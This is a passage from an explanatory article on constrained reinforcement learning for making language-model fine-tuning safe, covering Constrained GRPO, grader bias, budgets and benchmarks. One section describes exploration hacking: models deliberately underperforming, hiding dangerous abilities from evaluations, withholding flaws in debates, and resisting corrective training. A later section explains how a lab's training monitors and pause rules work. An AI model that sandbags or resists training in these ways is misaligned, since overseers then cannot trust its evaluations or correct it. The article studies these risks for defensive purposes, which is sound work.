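In a small problem where every action has a probability of at least 0.1, this is 100ε, which is manageable. For the 500-token answer, it is about 10³⁰¹ε. Keeping it below 0.1 would require an ε of about 10⁻³⁰², but computer rounding errors are typically 10⁻¹⁶ or more. Larger batches reduce ε but can't bring it that low, so the theorem provides no useful limit for language models.

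The experiments are more encouraging. Li, Ju and Shroff tested the optimistic and ordinary methods on a problem with the same rewards and budget as the two-action example, a reference policy that plays A 30% of the time, and β = 0.05. The reference policy is already optimal here, so the algorithm only has to find the multiplier and return to that policy. The optimistic method did so, while the ordinary one kept oscillating.

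The researchers also trained a reproduction of Alpaca-7B with Safe RLHF's reward and cost models, and used the same models to judge the results. The optimistic method met the safety constraint and scored higher than the ordinary method on both helpfulness and safety. But the researchers deliberately chose large step sizes that made the ordinary method unstable. The test shows that optimism makes training more robust to poorly chosen step sizes. It doesn't show how much optimism would help when the step sizes are well tuned.

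### Training that stops short of the optimum

Training can stop short of the optimal policy even when the data and the model are good enough to reach it. A proof that every optimal policy is safe then does not show that the trained policy is safe. Suppose a safe action earns a reward of 1 and a harmful one earns 0.9, with no cost budget. The only optimal policy always takes the safe action, but an agent that never tries that action will settle on the harmful one and earn 90% of the best possible reward while doing harm every time.

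A stronger theorem could cover nearly optimal policies. In this example, a policy whose reward is within ε of the best possible reward takes the harmful action at most 10ε of the time. To keep that rate below 1%, training has to get within 0.001 of the best possible reward. An engineer who doesn't know the best possible reward can't tell whether training has come that close.

An agent may miss the better action by accident, as in the two-junction example, where turning right at only one junction earns nothing. A capable language model might also avoid it on purpose. In exploration hacking, a model strategically changes what it explores during reinforcement learning to influence the result. For example, a model that could solve a problem might keep giving poor answers so that training never reinforces the good one.

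*Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, another research agenda from the AI Security Institute, points out that this could allow harm even when every reward-optimal policy is safe and holds nothing back. In its example, two models debate a question so that a person can judge the answer. If one model can find the flaw in an argument but chooses not to mention it, the person may reach the wrong conclusion.

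*A conceptual framework for exploration hacking* describes three risks. A model could hide dangerous abilities from a safety evaluation, avoid learning useful skills such as safety research, or resist training meant to correct its behaviour. The last risk is the most relevant to safe fine-tuning, because a multiplier depends only on the answers the model gives during training. The framework also lists five conditions for exploration hacking, starting with the model's awareness that it is in training and that its answers are scored.

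Language models can be trained to resist reinforcement learning. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to underperform selectively. These models resisted reinforcement learning meant to bring out their abilities in biosecurity and AI research tasks, while still performing well on related tasks. Because the models were trained to resist, this does not show how often resistance would arise by itself. The researchers also found that current frontier models sometimes reason explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they have enough information about their training, and do so more often when they pick up this information indirectly from their surroundings.

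A KL penalty can make the problem worse if the reference policy already withholds good answers. Suppose it gives a good answer worth 1 once in a million times and otherwise gives answers worth 0. With β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the good answer's weight by about 22,000, so even the optimal policy gives it only 2% of the time. With β = 0.05, the optimal policy gives it almost always, but the answer still has to be sampled during training, and 100,000 samples from the reference policy have only about a 10% chance of including it.

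AISI asks whether KL penalties, bonuses for randomness or other kinds of regularisation could prevent exploration hacking without slowing learning too much. Randomness helps most when there are few actions to try. In a long answer, a few random tokens are more likely to produce nonsense than a solution the model was withholding.

AISI also suggests ways to detect the behaviour. Researchers could take many samples from a model they trust and use the best ones to estimate how much a model should gain from exploring, which would give them a minimum standard for training even though the optimum is unknown. In a debate or another game between two models, they could freeze one player and continue training its opponent. If the frozen player's reward hardly falls, this is some evidence that neither side was holding back a winning move. A weak opponent would also fail to lower that reward, so the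 test depends on the opponent's ability.

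## Which of these methods fit the way models are trained now?

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then shape how it answers in a second stage called post-training, which often includes reinforcement learning. At that point they have a reference model, one or more graders that score answers, and enough computing power to sample several answers to each prompt. A grader may be a neural network, another language model, or a program that checks whether a sum is right.

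Developers do not know the optimal multiplier or the lowest violation rate a useful model could achieve, and they rarely have a policy certified as safe. This rules out methods like OptPess-LP, which need a safe policy with a known cost and keep statistics for every state. Methods that work from measured scores fit better, such as learned multipliers, fixed penalties found by trial and error, and one-shot alignment. CPO needs no outside knowledge, but its approximate matrix inversion is a burden for a model with billions of parameters. Simpler algorithms already limit how far each update moves the model.

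### How GRPO compares answers

PPO, the algorithm in Safe RLHF, trains an extra network called a critic to predict how well an answer will score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the critic with a comparison. The program samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives answer i the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

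where r_i is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 give advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. Training then makes the first two answers more likely and the others less likely. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction, such as 20%, in one update, and a KL penalty usually keeps the model close to the reference policy.

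The model learns nothing from a group of answers that all score the same. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026), which trained a model that reads both images and text, therefore kept only the harmful requests to which the model sometimes but not always gave a harmful answer. Based on four sample answers per request, 130 of the 598 candidates remained.

### Constrained GRPO

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adds learned multipliers to GRPO. An answer has a cost of 1 if it violates a constraint and 0 if it does not, so the average cost is the violation rate. An engineer can set a target rate of 1% without knowing which weight would produce it, because dual ascent adjusts the weights on reward and cost during training. The two weights always sum to 1, and the multiplier is the cost weight divided by the reward weight. For example, weights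 of 0.1 on reward and 0.9 on cost correspond to a multiplier of 9.

The program also has to normalise the scores within each group, and it matters whether it does this before or after combining reward and cost. Suppose four answers have rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 and costs of 1, 0, 0 and 0, with weights of 0.5. The combined scores are 0, 0.5, 0 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.217. Girgis and colleagues prove that normalising these scores is equivalent to normalising reward and cost separately and then giving each an effective weight of

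$$\tilde\lambda=\lambda\,\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_S},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of that reward or cost and σ_S is that of the combined score. Here the effective weight is 0.5 × 0.5/0.217 = 1.15 for reward and 0.5 × 0.433/0.217 = 1.00 for cost. If the program normalises each part first and then combines them, both weights stay at 0.5. The resulting advantages are:

| Order | Correct but violates the constraint | Correct and safe | Wrong but safe (two answers) |
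|---|---|---|---|
| Combine, then normalise | −0.58 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| Normalise, then combine | −0.37 | 0.79 | −0.21 |

Within this group, combining before normalising follows the Lagrangian more closely. With a multiplier of 1, a correct answer that violates the constraint is worth the same as a wrong but safe one, and only the first row of the table gives them equal values. Normalising first gives rare violations extra weight. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which normalises first, does not optimise the original Lagrangian exactly.

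Combining reward and cost before normalising can make the penalty for a violation independent of the weight on cost in some groups of answers. Suppose a group has four correct answers, one of which violates the constraint. Only cost differs between the answers, and normalisation scales that difference to the same size whether the weight is 0.01 or 0.99, so the violating answer gets an advantage of −1.73 either way. If the program normalises reward and cost separately before combining them, the advantage is −0.017 with the smaller weight and −1.71 with the larger one, so the multiplier still controls the penalty.

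Han found a case where this failure is complete. On harmful requests, the reward was 1 minus the estimated probability p that the answer gave harmful help, and the penalty was λp. The total is 1 − (1 + λ)p, and normalising it cancels the factor 1 + λ, so raising the multiplier λ has no effect. The multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but the harm rate was 10.2%, compared with 8.9% for ordinary GRPO without a budget.

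Neither order helps if no answer in a group violates the constraint. At a violation rate of 1%, only about 15% of groups of 16 answers contain a violation, so the other 85% provide no information about cost.

### Results for grids, driving and arithmetic

Girgis and colleagues first trained an agent to cross a 10 × 10 grid, a fifth of it lava, while keeping its battery above 10%. The target rate for each kind of violation was 1%. When the program combined first, both rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, and results varied more between runs. When it normalised first, the rates rose towards the targets, so the agent used the violations it was allowed. In a test with fixed weights, combining first drove lava visits close to their minimum even at a weight of 0.01, as the example with four correct answers would suggest.

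The driving test used NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark built from recorded traffic scenes, and a 3-billion-parameter model already trained on human driving. The constraints required the model to avoid causing collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each in at least 99% of scenes. The table gives results for difficult real scenes, except for the last column, which gives the benchmark's overall score for synthetic scenes.

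| Method | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Right direction | Overall score | Overall score, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 97.8% | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO on the overall score | 89.7% | 80.0% | 94.7% | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| Constrained GRPO, combining first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 98.7% | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalising first | 95.7% | 92.8% | 98.9% | 0.774 | 0.516 |
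| PPO with learned multipliers | 98.6% | 89.1% | 99.4% | 0.737 | 0.536 |

The constraints helped, but no method met all three targets. The version that normalises first still caused a collision in 4.3% of scenes, more than four times the target rate. One likely reason is that the test scenes were harder than the training scenes, and a multiplier responds only to violations in training. PPO avoided collisions better but made less progress along the route, and it requires a critic.

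In the arithmetic test, the model was rewarded for short answers, with correctness and format as constraints. Normalising first gave 88.7% correct answers with a 7-billion-parameter model. Combining first gave 73.1%, with answers less than half as long. PPO with learned multipliers reached 89.1%. The test involves nothing dangerous, but it shows whether a multiplier can stop a model from neglecting a requirement to earn an easier reward.

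### SafeDojo

A robot can't safely try 16 versions of a movement to see which ones hit something. *SafeDojo* (2026) therefore samples the group of movements inside a learned video model, which predicts what the camera would see after each one. One network estimates progress on the task, and another estimates the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step. As in Constrained GRPO, SafeDojo normalises reward and cost separately and adjusts a multiplier.

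In a simulated benchmark with obstacles near the target object, a robot arm trained with SafeDojo completed 53.25% of tasks without a collision, compared with 45.00% for SafeVLA, the best competing method. With obstacles elsewhere along the path, which SafeDojo had not trained on, the results were almost equal, at 49.62% and 49.50%. On a real robot, SafeDojo averaged 70% across five tasks, though over a modest number of trials. Collisions remained common. With obstacles near the target, the simulated arm completed 64.5% of tasks in total, so about one in six successes included a collision.

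The budget capped the average contact probability over the 16 riskiest steps of a movement at 0.2. If contact is certain in three of those steps and impossible in the rest, the average is 3/16, or about 0.19, so every movement could include a brief collision and still meet the budget. The selected policy had a predicted cost of 0.101, but *SafeDojo* acknowledges that this does not show that the robot meets the original constraint in use.

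The results also depended heavily on the multiplier's starting value. On one task, safe success was 38% with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. The run had only 20 to 100 updates, and each changed the multiplier by 0.05 times the excess cost. If the cost stayed 0.1 below the budget, 20 updates would lower the multiplier only from 0.6 to 0.5. A learned multiplier that changes so little is close to a fixed one, so someone has to find a good starting value by trial.

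The method also needed unsafe data. For each set of tasks, the video model and the contact network learned from 1,500 simulated recordings, half of which contained collisions.

### A benchmark for clinical agents

*GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds a CMDP from 2,428 records of visits to general practitioners. An agent can question, examine, test, diagnose or treat a simulated patient, or refer them to a specialist. The reward depends on correct diagnosis and treatment. The costs include failing to refer a patient who needs a specialist, referring one who does not, and spending too much on tests.

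None of the 16 models they tested did well on both kinds of referral error. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best diagnostic accuracy, at 70.0%, but missed 67.2% of the necessary referrals. Kimi K2.6 missed only 40.3% but wrongly referred 71.8% of the patients whom a general practitioner could have treated. (Newer models have since replaced both.)

Chen and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and Constrained GRPO.

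| Model | Correct diagnosis | Missed referrals | Unnecessary referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.4% | 89.6% | 21.1% |
| GRPO | 48.5% | 83.6% | 28.5% |
| Constrained GRPO | 52.2% | 82.1% | 26.1% |

Constrained GRPO did best on diagnosis, but it still missed more than four in five necessary referrals. It beat GRPO on that measure by three patients out of 201, which could easily be chance. The multiplier on safety was capped at 6 to keep training stable. If the model needed a heavier penalty to start referring patients, the cap would have prevented that penalty from being applied.

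The example also shows why the achievable cost is hard to know. A model that referred everyone would miss no referrals but would fail every patient who needed ordinary treatment. How low both error rates can be at the same time depends on what the model can learn, which nobody can determine from the patient records.

### Choosing a budget

Theoretical work usually assumes that the budget is given. Li, Ju and Shroff, for example, treat the minimum score for each objective as an input. An operator might base the budget on the needs of the product, such as allowing the model to help with at most a few percent of harmful requests, but the chosen figure can be too loose to have an effect or too strict to reach. In one set of Han's runs, a budget of 20% left the measured harm rate at 12.0%, about the same as the 12.2% without a budget. A budget of 10% reduced it to 7.6%, and a budget of 5% reduced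 it to 6.5%. With the 5% budget, the multiplier was still rising when training stopped after 80 steps.

Older work looks for the point where a higher score from the reward model stops being useful. A reward model only approximates what people want, so training hard enough on it produces answers that score well but read badly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that even a nearly perfect reward model is at best correlated with how useful the chatbot is. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) calls the score at which quality starts to fall a proxy point and uses it as a threshold.

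The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. Its answers received one score for matching the wording of a reference answer and another for matching its intent. Separate automatic measures stood in for human judgement. The researchers tracked all of these over ten training runs, fitted a surface to the results and used the two scores at its highest point as thresholds. They then trained the model to hit both thresholds while staying as close as possible to the original model.

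This worked better than a fixed weighting of the two scores. Thresholds set 10% too high let the model go past the point where the scores were useful, and thresholds set 10% too low kept it from reaching the best quality. The proxy points also depended on each other, so finding the thresholds together worked better than finding them one at a time.

Ten runs of 128,000 steps would take a lot of compute for a large model, so Moskovitz and colleagues also tried Nelder–Mead, a search method that adjusts the thresholds during a single run of 256,000 steps. It reached good results but sometimes settled on a local optimum, and the range of workable thresholds was small enough that the starting guesses may already have included a decent pair. Both approaches need some access to the true measure of quality.

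Later work has not removed that requirement. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the idea to a reward model based on a language model. The researchers trained models several times to maximise that reward model's score, used a separate "gold" model to see where quality began to fall, and kept the most conservative proxy point. One-shot alignment can explore the trade-off with less training because it calculates the expected cost at each multiplier beforehand, as long as the graders are accurate and the model can match the formula.

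If the multiplier rises during training while violations stay level, the budget may be impossible to meet. It may also be that normalisation is cancelling the multiplier's effect, the run is too short, or the grader is flagging violations that didn't happen. Loosening the budget fixes only the first problem.

### How many answers does it take to measure a violation rate?

Suppose the true violation rate is 1% and an engineer wants to estimate it to within 0.2 percentage points with 95% confidence. The number of independent answers needed is

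$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times0.01\times0.99}{0.002^2}\approx 9{,}500.$$

A training batch is usually much smaller. A batch of 512 answers would contain about five violations on average, and chance alone would typically put the measured rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 1.4%. The multiplier reacts to that noise. Averaging over 19 batches would provide enough answers, but the model changes between batches, so the average would partly describe older versions of it.

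Answers to the same prompt are also correlated, so if one is harmful, the others are more likely to be. With groups of 16 and a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the engineer would need 5.5 times as many answers, or about 52,000. Sampling one answer to each of many different prompts would measure the rate of harmful answers more efficiently, but GRPO requires several answers to each prompt.

### Errors in the grader

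Collecting more samples doesn't correct a grader's bias. If a grader catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of safe answers, a true violation rate of 1% is measured as about 2.8%. Even a model with no violations would have a measured rate of 2%, so it could never meet a 1% budget, and the multiplier would keep rising throughout training.

In Han's general analysis, if a grader's average is too high by b and the multiplier settles between zero and its cap, the true rate ends up at the budget minus b. Han used an open 4-billion-parameter model as the grader, with budgets of 10% each for harmful answers and unnecessary refusals. On harmless requests, the grader put the refusal rate at 18% when it was really 2%, so the true rate would have had to be −6% for the graded rate to meet the budget. The multiplier on refusals therefore kept rising, which pushed the model to answer more requests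 and made the harm budget harder to meet.

The remedy was to rescale the grader's scores so that their average matched that of labelled examples, while keeping their order. About 200 labels per question reduced the bias to around one percentage point. Han used the rescaled scores for the penalty and the multiplier but kept the original ones in the reward, because rescaling can give slightly different answers identical scores. The average harm rate over three runs was 4.8%, compared with 7.6% for the original scores with the same budget and 8.9% for ordinary GRPO.

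Standard tests of graders can miss this problem because they often measure only whether harmful answers rank above harmless ones. Han distorted another grader's scores without changing their order. When the scores were too high, both multipliers rose to their cap of 10 in all three runs. When the scores were too low, the multiplier on harm fell to zero and the budget had no effect.

The labels came from a language model too, and the same model judged the final results. In a check of 200 answers, it flagged 72% of those that a human annotator considered harmful. A second judge that could see the images was stricter. It put one trained model's harm rate at 12.6%, above a 10% budget, while the first judge put it at 7.1%. The two judges largely agreed on which models were safer, which is easier to establish than whether a model is within its budget.

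A grader's bias can also change as the model learns. In Han's runs, the error on refusals stayed between 14 and 18 percentage points, but the error on harm changed as the policy changed, so labels collected before training would have been out of date. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends testing the finished system with new human judgements and adversarial prompts rather than relying on a high score from the reward model.

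Small errors matter most for policies that take as much risk as the limit allows, as optimal ones often do. *Safety Game* (2025), which chooses between finished answers under a strict risk limit, proves that a tiny error in a score or in the limit can make the best mixture of answers look too risky, so that the method returns a safe fallback answer instead. An engineer can guard against this by keeping the policy's risk below the limit, which lowers the reward, or by making the penalty rise gradually near the limit.

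### Averages that hide dangerous prompts

A model can keep its overall violation rate under a 1% limit and still fail on most dangerous prompts. Suppose 99% of prompts are ordinary, with a violation rate of 0.1%, and 1% are dangerous, with a violation rate of 60%. The overall rate is 0.7%.

Han's results also varied in this way, though less. The model with an average harm rate of 4.8% gave harmful answers to 10.1% of the image-based attacks in one collection. On HADES, a set of attacks not used in training, the rate was 12.8%, much lower than the 28.9% for ordinary GRPO but above the 10% budget.

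An engineer can set a separate budget for each kind of prompt. Ten kinds would need ten multipliers, and at a rate of 1%, one measurement would take about 95,000 independent answers. The budgets would still cover only the dangers that someone had listed.

### Does training on verifiable rewards preserve safety?

Much post-training now has no safety objective. It rewards a model for answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a maths problem or code that passes its tests. This could weaken or undo the model's earlier safety training.

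Cho, Song and colleagues, in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, give conditions under which it does. The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each kind of answer by w = exp(g/β), where g is its success rate. If s is the probability that such an answer is safe, the average safety changes by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]},$$

with both terms calculated under the reference policy. The change is zero if success and safety are independent. But suppose half of a model's answers succeed, and that 85% of the successful ones and 95% of the others are safe. Training that leaves only successful answers would then lower safety from 90% to 85%.

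Cho and colleagues also give a bound that does not require independence, but it can be too loose to help. Safety is measured from 0 to 1, yet if the reference model solves 10% of problems and β is very small, the bound allows safety to change by 3. When β is that small, the bound restricts the change only if the reference model already solves more than half of the problems.

The independence assumption is most plausible for harmful requests where no answer earns a reward. The formula leaves the reference policy unchanged for those prompts. However, one network answers every prompt, so training it on mathematics can still change how it responds to a request for a weapon. The proof treats each prompt separately, so it does not cover this effect.

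In the experiments, training on verifiable rewards lowered the rate of harmful answers by an average of 3.2 percentage points across five collections of harmful prompts, while supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions raised it by 24.8. But some models got worse after training on verifiable rewards. On the largest collection, with 1,000 prompts, a 32-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 15.7%. Part of the average decrease came from a mathematics model whose rate on those prompts fell from 62.6% to 52.6% or 38.0%, depending on the training run.

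The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is also slightly uneven. The two supervised models solved 60.0% and 53.3% of the problems in a hard mathematics competition, while the 32-billion-parameter model trained on verifiable rewards solved 16.7%. The supervised models had changed much more, which may account for some of the harm. Developers therefore still have to repeat the safety tests after training on verifiable rewards.

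### What laboratories report about their own training

OpenAI trains its models to respond safely to harmful requests and treats this training as one of several safeguards (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*). The other safeguards matter because a model can pass its safety tests and then fail in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in new ways that existing tests had missed. The company suspended access to the model, then used the failures to build new tests and improve its alignment training.

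Harm can also happen before training ends, because many models now train with tools that let them run programs and act on other computer systems. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI used the pause to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring, and kept its largest planned run on hold.

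According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the new monitoring uses classifiers to inspect the model's internal activity at every token. Automated investigators then examine suspicious cases for signs such as unauthorised access or data theft. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run.

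These rules serve a different purpose from a cost budget. A run of a million episodes could contain 10,000 violations and still meet a 1% budget. That many would be unacceptable if each one meant breaking into someone else's computer. Pausing works more like a robot's fallback policy, but it limits the damage only if the monitors detect the problem in time.
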